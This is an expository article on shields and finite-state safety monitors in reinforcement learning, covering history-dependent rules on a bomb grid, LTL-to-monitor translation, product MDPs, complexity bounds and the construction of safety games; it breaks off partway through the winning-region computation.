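# Shielding and safety automata in reinforcement learning: enforcing history-dependent safety rules with finite-state monitors

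## Safety rules that depend on what happened before

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its choices to make the total reward as large as possible. This procedure does not prevent the agent from doing harm while it learns. Engineers can therefore add a monitor, or safety automaton, which is a finite-state machine that follows the agent's history step by step and enters a violation state once the agent has broken a given rule. A shield combines a monitor with a decision rule that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Monitors matter most for rules about sequences of events, such as a limit on how long a robot may remain in a dangerous place, because whether the next action breaks such a rule depends on earlier steps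 as well as the agent's present situation.

### A robot on a grid with bombs

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, simulated a robot on a nine-by-nine grid with walls, four bombs and several coloured regions. The robot had to visit the regions in a fixed order without crashing into a wall or spending more than two consecutive steps on a bomb. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, use a grid of the same size with a simpler task. The robot can move left, right, up or down, or choose Stay, and the attempt ends with a reward of 1 when it enters a coloured cell. Adding the two-step bomb limit to this simpler task gives a convenient running example.

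The mathematical model of such a world is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (here the 81 cells), a starting state, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. In Goodall and Belardinelli's grid, the robot has a 0.1 probability of taking another action at random instead of the chosen one. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached its cell.

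A policy determines how the agent chooses actions. The simplest kind is memoryless, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state. It assigns each state either one action or a probability for each action. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 that is twenty steps away counts for about 0.36. When reward is the only concern, some memoryless policy is always among the best, so memory brings no advantage.

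At the start, the agent does not know the transition probabilities or the rewards, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), another grid-world study, the learner begins with an exploration rate of 0.4, so it explores on about four steps in ten, and this rate takes some 6,900 episodes to fall by half. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, name exploration as one reason reinforcement learning gives no safety guarantee. They add that an agent that has stopped exploring and only takes the actions it estimates to be best may still choose an unsafe one, even if its designers penalised such actions during learning.

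Most of what the robot observes is irrelevant to safety. A label is the set of safety-relevant facts that are true at a step. In the bomb grid, the label is either "bomb" or empty in each of the 81 cells. The robot's path is the sequence of cells it passes through, and its trace is the corresponding sequence of labels. Two robots at opposite ends of the grid can produce the same trace, in which case the bomb rule applies to both in the same way. Some rules concern the agent's actions as well. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a hot-water tank whose inflow valve, once switched, must keep its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. A trace for that rule has to record both the valve commands and the water level.

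### The same cell and the same action

Suppose cell b holds a bomb and the cells around it, including c, are clear. The table shows what happens when a robot visits b twice.

| Step | Cell | Label | Steps in a row on a bomb | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c | empty | 0 | move to b |
| 1 | b | bomb | 1 | Stay |
| 2 | b | bomb | 2 | move to c |
| 3 | c | empty | 0 | move to b |
| 4 | b | bomb | 1 | Stay |
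| 5 | b | bomb | 2 | Stay |
| 6 | b | bomb | 3: violation | |

The robot is in the same state and picks the same action at steps 1, 4 and 5, but it breaks the rule only at step 5. The only difference is in the preceding labels, which the cell does not record. Such a rule is called history-dependent, or non-Markovian, because the current state and action alone are not enough to determine whether it has been violated.

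A memoryless policy can handle cell b in three ways, each with a drawback. If it always picks Stay there, the robot breaks the rule at its third step on the bomb. If it never picks Stay, the robot keeps the rule, barring slips, but gives up a second step that the rule permits and that might be useful. If it picks Stay with some probability p, the robot breaks the rule whenever the policy picks Stay twice in a row, which happens with probability p² on each visit. For p = 0.1 that is 1% per visit, but over a hundred visits the chance of at least one violation is about 63%.

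Here a cautious memoryless policy at least remains safe, but under other rules it cannot. One of Goodall and Belardinelli's test rules requires a robot that reaches a bomb to stay there for one more step. Combined with the two-step limit, this means that every visit to a bomb must last exactly two steps. A memoryless policy manages this only if it picks Stay the first time and something else the second time, which has probability p(1 − p), at most one quarter. So the best such policy gets three out of four visits wrong on average, while a robot that tracks how long it has been on the bomb gets every visit right, again ignoring slips. The robot could try to avoid bombs, but on a slippery grid it may land on one by accident. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that for rules more complex than the simplest kind, memoryless policies may miss the required level of safety or get less reward than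 they could while meeting it.

### Adding a counter to the state

The agent does not need its whole history to escape this difficulty. With two possible labels per step there are 2¹⁰⁰ different traces of a hundred steps, and nearly everything in them is irrelevant to the rule. What matters is the fourth column of the table, the number of steps in a row on a bomb. This counter starts at 0, goes up by one whenever the label is "bomb" and returns to 0 whenever the label is empty. If it reaches 3 it stays there for good, because a later departure from the bomb does not undo the violation. The counter is already a complete monitor with four states, of which the last is the violation state. (More complicated rules call for a systematic translation into such a machine.)

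The product state is the pair of environment state and monitor state. When the robot is in cell b, its product state is (b, 1) or (b, 2). Choosing Stay is harmless in (b, 1) but a violation in (b, 2), and a policy that looks only at the current pair can treat the two differently. Such a policy is memoryless over pairs, although its choices can appear to depend on history to someone who observes only the cells. The pairs also form a Markov decision process, because the robot moves between cells with the same probabilities as before, the rewards do not change, and the counter updates deterministically from the new label.

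Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the probability that a policy breaks the rule equals the probability that it ever reaches a product state in which the monitor is in the violation state. This reduces a problem about whole histories to one about reaching certain states, which standard methods can solve in time polynomial in the number of product states.

That number can still grow large. The bomb counter turns 81 states into at most 324. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a grid of 225 cells with a monitor of 22 states gives 4,950 product states. Goodall and Belardinelli have a rule that also has a 22-state monitor. After reaching a bomb, the robot must get to a cell of another marked type and stay there for two steps, all within ten steps. Most of the states in such a monitor track the deadline, so a longer deadline generally means a larger monitor.

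### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

A monitor can detect a violation only if it happens at a particular moment, which limits the rules the monitor can enforce. In *Defining Liveness*, a paper on concurrent programs, Alpern and Schneider (1985) distinguished safety properties, which are always violated at such a moment, from other properties. The literature on shielding still uses their distinction. They treat a property as the set of infinite sequences that satisfy it. It is a safety property if every sequence outside the set has a bad prefix, meaning a finite beginning whose infinite continuations all lie outside the set. For the bomb rule, the bad prefixes are exactly the finite traces in which "bomb" occurs at three steps in a row.

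This definition depends only on the rule, not on what the robot can physically do. A robot in the middle of a bomb field that is too wide to leave in time is certain to break the rule. After one step there, however, its trace is not yet a bad prefix, because an empty label at the next step would satisfy the rule. Predicting the violation requires a model of the environment as well as the monitor.

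Liveness properties, the counterpart of safety properties, require that something good eventually happens, and no finite history can prove that it won't. For example, "the robot eventually reaches a coloured cell" is a liveness property, because the robot may still arrive after a million steps of wandering. With a deadline, "the robot reaches a coloured cell within 30 steps" is a safety property, because any violation is certain by the end of step 30.

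Many practical requirements combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the instruction to reach a coloured cell without touching a bomb first has a safety part, which forbids touching a bomb before reaching the cell, and a liveness part, which requires the robot to reach the cell eventually. A monitor of bad prefixes covers only the safety part. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can sometimes help with liveness indirectly, for instance by keeping a delivery drone from draining its battery before it arrives. But this guarantees arrival only under further assumptions, such as that the agent keeps trying random actions and so eventually reaches its destination.

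The simplest safety properties are invariants, which must hold at every step and can be checked without looking back. "Never hit a wall" is an invariant, and so is the rule that the water in the tank must never fall below one litre. A monitor for an invariant needs only two states, "no violation so far" and "violation", because it tracks nothing else about the past. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that an established notion of safe exploration, under which the agent never visits an undesirable state, covers only invariants. It does not cover the bomb limit or the three-second rule for the valve.

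Whether a rule is an invariant also depends on what the designer includes in the state. In a second grid, Alshiekh and colleagues had an opponent circle around and forbade the robot to collide with it. That rule needs no memory as long as the state includes the opponent's position. Similarly, the bomb limit depends on history when the states are cells, but it becomes an invariant over product states, where the robot must never enter a pair whose counter is at 3. The counter works because four values are enough. A rule that the robot's steps on bombs must never outnumber its steps on clear cells is also a safety property, but the difference between the two totals can grow without bound, so no finite-state machine can track it. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore restrict themselves to regular safety properties, whose bad prefixes a finite-state machine can recognise.

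Researchers disagree about how to use a monitor. Alshiekh and colleagues block every action after which a violation could become unavoidable. Where no action is risk-free, Könighofer and colleagues would allow an action if the lowest achievable probability of a later violation does not exceed a safety threshold, epsilon. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) examines shields for this purpose, including some that keep no record of the history. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) builds the monitor into the agent's objective and penalises unsafe behaviour through a constraint signal separate from the reward. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, the designers start without a model of the environment, so they learn one from observations and compute the shield from it. Researchers also disagree about how shields affect exploration, which they can speed up or hamper,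 and about how much a guarantee is worth when the real environment differs from the model. Another question is whether the people who rely on a monitor can understand its rule and its interventions.

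## How a safety rule is turned into a finite-state monitor

Engineers who block actions, penalise violations or learn a model of the environment all start with a monitor that recognises every bad prefix of the rule. The four-state bomb counter was easy to find by inspection, but for longer rules engineers need an exact definition of a monitor and a procedure for deriving one from a written rule.

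### The parts of a monitor

A monitor has five parts, written (Q, Σ, Δ, q₀, V). Q is a finite set of states, and q₀ is the starting state. The alphabet Σ contains every label the monitor can read. If the designer chooses m safety-relevant facts, each either true or false at a given step, there are 2ᵐ labels. The transition function Δ assigns exactly one next state to every pair of state and label, so the monitor is deterministic. V contains the violation states, and the other states are live. The monitor is correct for a safety property if it ends in V after reading a bad prefix and in a live state after reading any other finite history.

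The letter F has opposite meanings in different papers. Goodall and Belardinelli use it for the violation states, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues use it for the safe ones. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) also uses F for the safe states, and adds the condition that a transition can end in a safe state only if it starts in one. A correct monitor always meets this condition, because no continuation can make a bad prefix safe. The violation states can therefore be merged into a single state that the monitor never leaves.

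For the bomb rule, Q = {0, 1, 2, 3}, q₀ = 0 and V = {3}. The only relevant fact is "bomb", so there are two labels. The table gives Δ in full.

| Current state | Next state on an empty label | Next state on "bomb" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 (violation) | 3 | 3 |

On the trace bomb, bomb, empty, bomb, bomb, bomb, empty, the monitor starts in state 0 and moves through states 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3. It enters the violation state, state 3, on the sixth label, which completes the first run of three bombs, and it stays there after the final empty label.

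No smaller monitor can enforce this rule. Two histories can share a monitor state only if they have the same future, meaning that every continuation leads to a violation after both or after neither. Breaking the rule takes three more bomb steps in a row from state 0, two from state 1, and one from state 2, so for any two of these states, some continuation breaks the rule from one but not the other. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest possible monitor has exactly one state for each class of histories with the same future. Counting these classes is often the quickest way to find how many states a monitor needs. If there are infinitely many classes, no finite monitor exists.

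For the water tank's valve rule, the monitor has to read actions as well as labels, so each letter of Σ becomes a pair of an action and a label. The rest of the definition stays the same. In Waga and colleagues' version of the rule, at least three time steps must lie between two changes of the valve. The monitor's state must therefore record the valve's position and whether the last change happened at the current step, one step ago or earlier. This gives 2 × 3 = 6 live states and one violation state.

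### From a formula to a monitor

Designers do not have to write the transition table by hand. Typically, as Waga and colleagues note, software generates the automaton from a formula in a temporal logic. The usual choice is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which adds operators about time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). A formula is true or false at each step of an infinite trace. The formula b, for "bomb", is true at a step whose label contains that fact. Four operators refer to later steps:

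- X φ ("next") is true if φ is true at the following step.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true now and at every later step.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step. The bomb rule requires at least one of any three consecutive labels to be free of bombs, which is written G(¬b ∨ X¬b ∨ XX¬b).

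Not every formula describes a safety property. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (2001) note that deciding whether a formula does is PSPACE-complete, so every known method takes exponential time on the hardest cases. They also mention a simple sufficient condition, which is that G and X are the formula's only temporal operators and "not" applies only to single facts. The bomb formula meets this condition.

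After the monitor reads a label, the formula reduces to what must hold from the next step on. Kupferman and Vardi give the rules for this reduction. A single fact becomes true or false, depending on the label. X φ becomes φ. G φ becomes the reduction of φ together with G φ itself. φ U ψ becomes true if ψ is true now. Otherwise, φ must be true now and φ U ψ must still hold from the next step on. When φ or ψ contains temporal operators, the rule for U uses their reductions instead. Kupferman and Vardi use these rules to build a more compact type of automaton, but a designer can also apply them directly and treat each distinct reduced formula as a monitor state.

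Let φ be the bomb formula. The translation then runs as follows:

1. The monitor starts with φ. An empty label makes ¬b true, so only φ remains. The label "bomb" makes ¬b false and removes one X from each of the other two parts. This leaves φ ∧ (¬b ∨ X¬b), so one of the next two steps must be clear.
2. From there, an empty label leads back to φ. A second "bomb" leaves ¬b from the bracket and a fresh (¬b ∨ X¬b) from φ. Since ¬b already implies the second of these, the remainder simplifies to φ ∧ ¬b, so the very next step must be clear.
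3. From φ ∧ ¬b, an empty label leads back to φ once more. A third "bomb" makes ¬b false and with it the whole remainder. No continuation can make it true again.

The procedure has produced four remainders, which match the states 0, 1, 2 and 3 of the table.

The same rules apply to the earlier instruction to reach a coloured cell without touching a bomb first, which is only partly a safety property. Its formula is ¬b U c, where c stands for "coloured cell". A label that contains c reduces the formula to true, a label with b but not c reduces it to false, and the empty label of a clear cell leaves it unchanged. The monitor therefore has three states, "due" (the formula is unchanged), "fulfilled" (true) and "violated" (false).

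A careless translation can detect violations too late. Kupferman and Vardi give the example G(p ∨ (Xq ∧ X¬q)). The bracketed part Xq ∧ X¬q requires q to be both true and false at the next step, so the rule fails as soon as p is false. A program that only applies the reduction rules produces the remainder q ∧ ¬q and detects the contradiction one label later. To prevent this delay, the translation has to check whether any continuation can still satisfy each remainder.

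Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton tight if it accepts every bad prefix, and fine if it accepts at least one bad prefix of every violating trace. They consider a fine automaton almost as useful as a tight one for verification, where engineers search a model for violations before using the system. A shield can tolerate less delay, because an alarm that comes one step after the violation is too late to block the action that caused it. Hidden contradictions in a formula can delay the alarm in this way, but Kupferman and Vardi do not expect such formulas to be common in practice.

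### Joining the monitor to the environment

Let S be the set of environment states, P the transition function and L the function that assigns a label to each state. The product with the monitor has the state set S × Q and the same actions and rewards as before. It starts in (s₀, Δ(q₀, L(s₀))), because the monitor reads the label of the first state before the agent acts. Its transition function is

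P⊗((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = Δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment moves at random from s to s′. The monitor then reads the label of s′ and moves to its only possible next state.

With this definition, Goodall and Belardinelli prove their result about the probability of a violation as follows. Because Δ is deterministic, each path of the environment has exactly one accompanying run of the monitor, and so it corresponds to exactly one path of pairs. The monitor adds no randomness, so any set of paths has the same probability in the environment as its counterpart has in the product. A path violates the rule exactly when its trace has a bad prefix, which is exactly when the accompanying run enters V. Therefore

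Pr(the policy breaks the rule) = Pr(the policy reaches a pair (s, q) with q in V).

The right-hand side is much easier to calculate. The probability of an eventual violation is 1 from every pair whose monitor state lies in V. From any other pair, it is the average of the probabilities from the possible next pairs, weighted by how likely each next pair is. This gives one linear equation per pair, and the violation probabilities are the smallest non-negative solution.

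Suppose the robot stands on bomb b with clear cells on all four sides. With probability 0.1 it slips and takes one of the four other actions, each equally likely. An attempt to leave fails only if the robot slips into Stay, which has probability 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so this is the risk of breaking the rule when it tries to leave from the pair (b, 2). From (b, 1), a robot that tries to leave at once breaks the rule on this visit only if it fails twice in a row, with probability 0.025² ≈ 0.0006. If it instead chooses Stay first, using the second step that the rule permits, it remains on b with probability 0.9 and then fails to leave with probability 0.025, a total risk of 0.9 × 0.025 = 0.0225. Choosing to stay for the second step therefore makes the visit 36 times as risky, though both policies would obey the rule if the robot never slipped.

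When the states are images, there are too many pairs to list. For experiments with the Atari game Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli train a recurrent neural network, whose internal memory summarises past observations, to predict the violation signal. The network has to learn to keep the information that the monitor would have stored. The equality above holds for the exact monitor, but it holds for the network only as far as the network's predictions are accurate.

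### What a larger monitor costs

In Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine that rescues divers. One of Goodall and Belardinelli's rules requires it to return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The monitor needs one state for each group of histories that allow the same continuations. One state covers all histories in which no deadline is running. After a pick-up, the number of steps left runs from 30 down to 1, which adds 30 states. The violation state brings the total to 32. Picking up a second diver before surfacing requires no extra states, because the first deadline falls earlier and a single return to the surface meets both.

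In general, a deadline of k steps needs k + 2 states. Goodall and Belardinelli report 31 states for their 30-step rule, one fewer than this count. They may count the pick-up as the first of the 30 steps, or they may leave out the violation state. The first explanation is more likely, since they give two states for the monitor of an invariant and so seem to include the violation state there.

The monitor's size also depends on the length of a time step. If an agent acts ten times a second, a 30-second deadline lasts 300 steps and needs about 300 states.

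A small change in a rule's wording can require a monitor with far more states. Suppose a robot must send a signal exactly ten steps after each time it is on a bomb, rather than within ten steps. One signal no longer satisfies all earlier obligations, so the monitor must record whether the robot was on a bomb at each of the last ten steps. That takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 live states, even though the formula is little more than ten X operators in a row.

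Most systems have several rules. The designer can run a monitor for each rule in parallel and register a violation as soon as any of them enters a violation state. The number of live states in the combined monitor is the product of the numbers in the individual monitors. The two-step bomb limit has 3 live states and the 30-step deadline has 31, so together they have 93, plus one shared violation state. Five rules with ten live states each would have 100,000. Invariants add no live states to the combined monitor, because each has only one. Another Seaquest rule combines a condition on when the submarine may surface with two invariants, that it must never run out of oxygen and never be hit by an enemy, and its monitor has only five states.

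Multiplying the monitors' state counts gives an upper limit on the size of the combined monitor, but rules about the same facts often need far fewer states. The monitor for the earlier rule that a robot which reaches a bomb must stay there for one more step also has three live states: one for a clear cell, one for a robot that has just arrived on a bomb and one for a robot that has already stayed. Combining it with the monitor for the two-step limit could produce nine live states, but only three combinations occur because both monitors track the same steps on the same bombs.

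Larger monitors also slow learning. With a 22-state monitor, the agent has to learn what to do in 22 times as many situations. Goodall and Belardinelli reduce this problem by reusing experience. The designer knows Δ, so the algorithm can use one observed move between cells to compute how the pair would have changed from every other monitor state. One real step can therefore provide up to 22 learning updates. When they turned this technique off, the agent learned slowly and reached only a low probability of safety.

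Computing time also grows. On the 225-cell grid with the 22-state monitor, the program runs at about 2,000 steps per second if it calculates the risks in advance, and about 525 if it recalculates them at each step from a learned model.

In the worst case, the automaton needs far more states. Kupferman and Vardi prove doubly exponential upper and lower bounds for an automaton that recognises all bad prefixes of a safety formula of length n. It needs at most 2^(2^O(n)) states, and for some formulas it needs at least 2^(2^Ω(√n)). Here O(n) is a quantity that grows at most in proportion to n, and Ω(√n) is one that grows at least in proportion to √n.

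The upper bound comes from two constructions. The first builds a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states for the same input. Its states are combinations of the parts of the formula that still have to be satisfied, and there can be exponentially many of them. A monitor must be deterministic, so the second construction tracks the set of all states the first automaton could be in. N states have 2^N subsets, so the monitor's size is at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

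For the lower bound, Kupferman and Vardi use a stream of n-bit code words and a special marker. The rule requires that the code word after the first marker not have appeared before. Any word could follow the marker, so the monitor must record exactly which of the 2ⁿ possible words have already appeared. There are 256 possible sets of words for n = 3 and more than four billion for n = 5. The formula for this rule has length on the order of n², which explains the square root in the bound.

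Few safety rules require such a complete record of the past, and the monitors in Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments have between 2 and 31 states. An engineer who only wants to follow a single run can also compute each monitor state when the run reaches it, instead of building the whole monitor first. This does not help with a shield that must be ready in advance, because its designer must examine every product state that could occur.

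### What finite memory can and cannot track

Some rules that no LTL formula can express still have a small monitor. Suppose a robot's warning light must be on at every even step, counting from 0, and may be on or off at odd steps. The monitor needs one state for even steps, one for odd steps and a violation state. An obvious attempt to write the rule in LTL, with p for "light on", is p ∧ G(p → XXp), which is too strict. It requires the light at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, but if the light is on at step 1, it also requires the light at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on, which the rule does not.

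No other LTL formula expresses the rule either. Consider the traces in which the light is on for m steps, off for one step and then on forever. By a standard result about LTL, a formula with n X operators has the same truth value on all of these traces with m greater than n. But the light is off at step m, so the robot breaks the rule when m is even and obeys it when m is odd. No formula is therefore true on exactly the traces that obey the rule. Goodall and Belardinelli accordingly describe regular safety properties as more expressive than the safety properties of LTL. In practice, the designer can add the fact "even step" to the label and write the rule as G(even → p).

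The earlier rule that steps on bombs must never outnumber steps on clear cells has no finite monitor, because each surplus of clear steps allows different futures and the surplus can grow without limit. A designer can cap the counted surplus at 20, for example, which gives 21 live states, one for each surplus from 0 to 20, and a violation state. The capped monitor is stricter than the rule, since it allows a robot with a surplus of 50 clear steps to take only 20 consecutive steps on bombs.

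For a liveness property without a deadline, V is empty, so the monitor never raises an alarm. A deadline of k steps solves this but requires about k states. The designer also has to choose k, and a deadline that is too short forbids acceptable behaviour.

Computer security researchers found a similar limit. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that monitor a program's execution and can halt it before it breaks a policy. As Basin (2012) summarises the result, these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties of traces. Schneider also introduced security automata, which specify exactly this class of policies.

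The result excludes policies that compare different runs. Suppose an observer must not be able to infer from a robot's route which region holds valuable goods. Whether a route reveals the region depends on the routes the robot would have taken if the goods had been elsewhere, and a monitor that reads only one trace has no access to those. The result also excludes limits on the probability of violation. A monitor can detect whether a given run broke the bomb rule, but a limit of 1% on the share of runs that break it applies to the whole set of runs. To check that limit, engineers need the product and its transition probabilities.

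Halting also works less well for a robot than for a program. A program that has stopped usually does no further harm, whereas a robot that stops on a bomb in state 2 breaks the rule at the next step. A monitor can refuse a command, but it cannot keep time from passing or the robot from slipping. A shield therefore has to replace a dangerous action with a better one while a better one still exists. Designers work out when it must intervene by solving a safety game between the agent and its environment. Monitors that can insert and suppress actions can also enforce some properties beyond safety.

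### Rules about real numbers

The labels so far have been sets of yes-or-no facts, but many physical rules concern distances, speeds and times. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces these facts with inequalities about a real-valued signal and gives each temporal operator a time window. G[a,b] φ requires φ to hold at every moment between a and b time units from now, and F[a,b] φ requires it to hold at least once in that window. For example, with time in seconds, G[0,100] F[0,20] (distance to the charger ≤ 1 metre) requires that, for every moment in the next 100 seconds, the robot is within a metre of its charger at least once in the 20 seconds starting then. Because both windows are finite, 120 seconds of signal are always enough to decide whether the robot satisfied the rule.

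Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce such rules while the agent is still learning. Their rules can involve moving targets, such as a charging station on a vehicle whose route the agent does not know. They do not build a finite-state monitor. Instead, they calculate how much time the agent has to spare in the worst case. For a single target, the formula is

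spare time = τ − (d + v·τ) / (u − w),

where τ is the time left, d the distance to the target, v the target's top speed, u the agent's top speed and w the strongest possible disturbance.

Suppose a robot has 20 seconds left to reach a charger 6 metres away. The charger moves at up to 0.2 metres per second and the robot at up to 1, though disturbances can slow the robot by up to 0.1. In the worst case, the robot has to cover 6 + 0.2 × 20 = 10 metres at 0.9 metres per second, which takes about 11.1 seconds and leaves 8.9 to spare. At each step, the program solves a small optimisation problem to correct the agent's action and keep the spare time from falling below zero. In control theory, a function used to keep a system within bounds in this way is called a control barrier function. When there are several targets, the program first looks for an order of visits that is feasible even in the worst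 case, then protects the tightest deadline.

This method avoids the growth in the number of states, but it assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction and that the designer knows upper limits for the disturbance and for each target's speed. It also limits how deeply the rules can nest temporal operators. Yüksel and colleagues outline a more cautious version for robots that have to turn before they can drive off, but leave a full analysis to later work. Their evidence comes from simulations.

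Rules written in linear temporal logic (LTL) modulo theories can still be turned into finite-state monitors. This logic has the same operators as LTL but allows conditions from a mathematical theory such as linear arithmetic, for example "the water level is below 10 litres" or "the inflow is more than twice the outflow". Each condition is either true or false at each step, so the designer can treat it as a proposition and translate the formula like any other LTL formula.

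The conditions are harder to handle because they depend on one another. "Below 10 litres" and "below 20 litres" give four combinations of true and false, but one is impossible because any level below 10 is also below 20. There can be up to 2ᵐ combinations for m conditions, and an arithmetic solver must rule out the impossible ones. The method therefore works only for theories in which a solver can always reach an answer. Whenever a shield replaces an action, it must also calculate an actual number, such as a valve setting, that makes the right conditions true.

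The monitor has finite memory. It can enforce a fixed limit of 10 litres, but it cannot enforce the rule that the water must never rise above its initial level, because it would have to store that level, which could be any real number.

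## The case for blocking every action that could lead to a violation

A monitor enters its violation state only once the agent has broken the rule, which is too late to prevent the violation. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore argue that a shield should block every action after which the environment could later force a violation, however unlikely that is, and allow all others. They give the example of a car heading for a cliff. Nothing abnormal happens until the car goes over the edge, but it has to brake long before that, while it can still stop.

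The bomb rule can create the same problem, even on a grid where the robot never slips. Suppose nine bombs fill a three-by-three block. When the robot steps onto the middle cell of one side, its counter rises to 1, and if it then moves to the centre, the counter rises to 2. The monitor is still in a live state, but every cell the robot can reach next holds a bomb, so any action will break the rule. The shield must therefore block the move to the centre. A shield that only checked whether an action breaks the rule immediately would allow that move and then have to block every action.

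Blocking these actions ensures that the agent obeys the rule from its first random step, provided that the shield's model of the environment is correct. The guarantee does not depend on the learning algorithm or on how much the agent has learned. In Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues treated a deep neural network as a black box and changed only the commands that would have violated the rules. They see keeping the shield separate from the agent as a practical advantage, because engineers can analyse a small shield even when they cannot analyse the agent.

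### From factory supervisors to shields

Control engineers studied a similar problem in the 1980s. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, describe a process by the sequences of events it can generate and add a supervisor that restricts those sequences. The supervisor can disable some events but not others. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, illustrate this with a coffee machine with two recipes, one that grinds the beans once and one that grinds them twice. The supervisor can disable brewing before the beans are ground and can disable a third grinding step, but it cannot stop a customer from pressing the button. After the first grinding step, it leaves both grinding and brewing enabled, so the machine determines which recipe it follows.

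The supervisor cannot control some events, so it may have to forbid a harmless event that an uncontrollable, harmful one could follow. Ramadge and Wonham reduce the question of whether a suitable supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable set of legal sequences. *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* (Wonham and Ramadge, 1987) shows how to compute this set when a finite-state machine can describe the behaviour. The procedure starts with all legal sequences and repeats one operation until the result no longer changes. In their later survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989), they name the separation of the uncontrolled process from its controller as the main advantage of their model, and warn that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of component processes.

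Computer scientists reached a similar idea by another route. According to Ehlers and colleagues, several researchers realised in the late 1980s that a program that keeps interacting with its environment must behave correctly for every possible input. These researchers began to treat designing such a program as a game against the environment, in which a correct program is a winning strategy.

In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues used such games to build the first shields, which they intended for computer hardware. A chip design may be too complex to verify, or may include purchased parts that came without source code. A shield is a small additional circuit that reads the design's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would endanger a critical rule. Earlier enforcement mechanisms halted the program, inserted or suppressed actions, or held actions back until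 they were known to be safe. None of these suits a circuit that must produce an output at every time step without knowing the next input.

One of Bloem and colleagues' examples is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. Both lights must never be green together, and both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. These two rules are invariants. A third rule requires both lights to be red for a moment before the green light passes from one road to the other, so the shield has to remember which road had the green light last. Their tool generated this shield in a fraction of a second.

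They also give a small example of why a shield must act before a violation occurs. If the output in the initial state differs from the current input, the system moves to a second state, where the next input alone determines whether it becomes unsafe. The shield can change outputs but not inputs, so it has to correct the first output.

Shields for hardware are designed on the assumption that violations are rare. After correcting a violation, the shield may alter the design's outputs for at most a fixed number of steps. If a second violation occurs during this recovery period, the shield enforces the rules without trying to keep its changes small. An exploring agent makes mistakes far more often than a nearly finished chip. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues built for reinforcement learning has no recovery period and checks each action separately.

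### Building the safety game

The construction starts from two finite-state automata that read pairs of a label and an action. One is the monitor for the rule. The other is an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that keeps only what is needed to predict violations. It has live states for sequences that are possible under the model and a mismatch state for those that are not.

The only condition on an abstraction is that no sequence the real environment can produce may lead to the mismatch state. The abstraction must therefore include all behaviour that can occur, but it may also include behaviour that never does, so it can be very coarse. Even when the environment has infinitely many states, the abstraction may need only finitely many. In a simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, a car drives around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, and its state consists of its position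 and heading. The shield receives only the side on which the car is less than 60 pixels from a wall. Their program computed this shield in two seconds.

A game state is a pair (q, m) of a monitor state q and an abstraction state m. In each round, the environment chooses a label ℓ, the agent answers with an action a, and both automata move:

δ((q, m), ℓ, a) = (Δ(q, (ℓ, a)), Δ_M(m, (ℓ, a))).

Here Δ is the monitor's transition function and Δ_M is the abstraction's. This product is like the earlier one, which paired the monitor with the environment itself, but it has no probabilities. The environment player can choose any label the abstraction allows, and we assume it chooses the worst one.

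The agent loses if the monitor enters a violation state while the abstraction is still in a live state. If the abstraction reaches its mismatch state first, the agent wins at once, because the environment has done something that the model excludes and the shield is not meant to cover such cases. The safe game states are therefore

G_safe = {(q, m) : q is live, or m is the mismatch state}.

All losing pairs can be merged into a single error state. The pairs with a mismatch can also be merged into a single state, from which the agent always wins. Alshiekh and colleagues call this a paradise state.

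### Computing the winning region

Some safe game states are already lost, like the centre of the bomb block. The winning region W contains the states from which the agent can avoid a violation for ever, whatever the environment does. To find it, a program starts with all safe states and removes lost ones round by round:

W₀ = G_safe

Wᵢ₊₁ = {g in Wᵢ : for every label ℓ there is an action a with δ(g, ℓ, a) in Wᵢ}

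The first round removes the states from which the environment can force a violation in one step. The second removes those from which it can force the play into a state that the first round removed, and so on. There are only finitely many states, so at some point a round removes nothing, and the states that remain form W. Written as a single formula, this is

W = νX. {g in G_safe : for every label ℓ there is an action a with δ(g, ℓ, a) in X},

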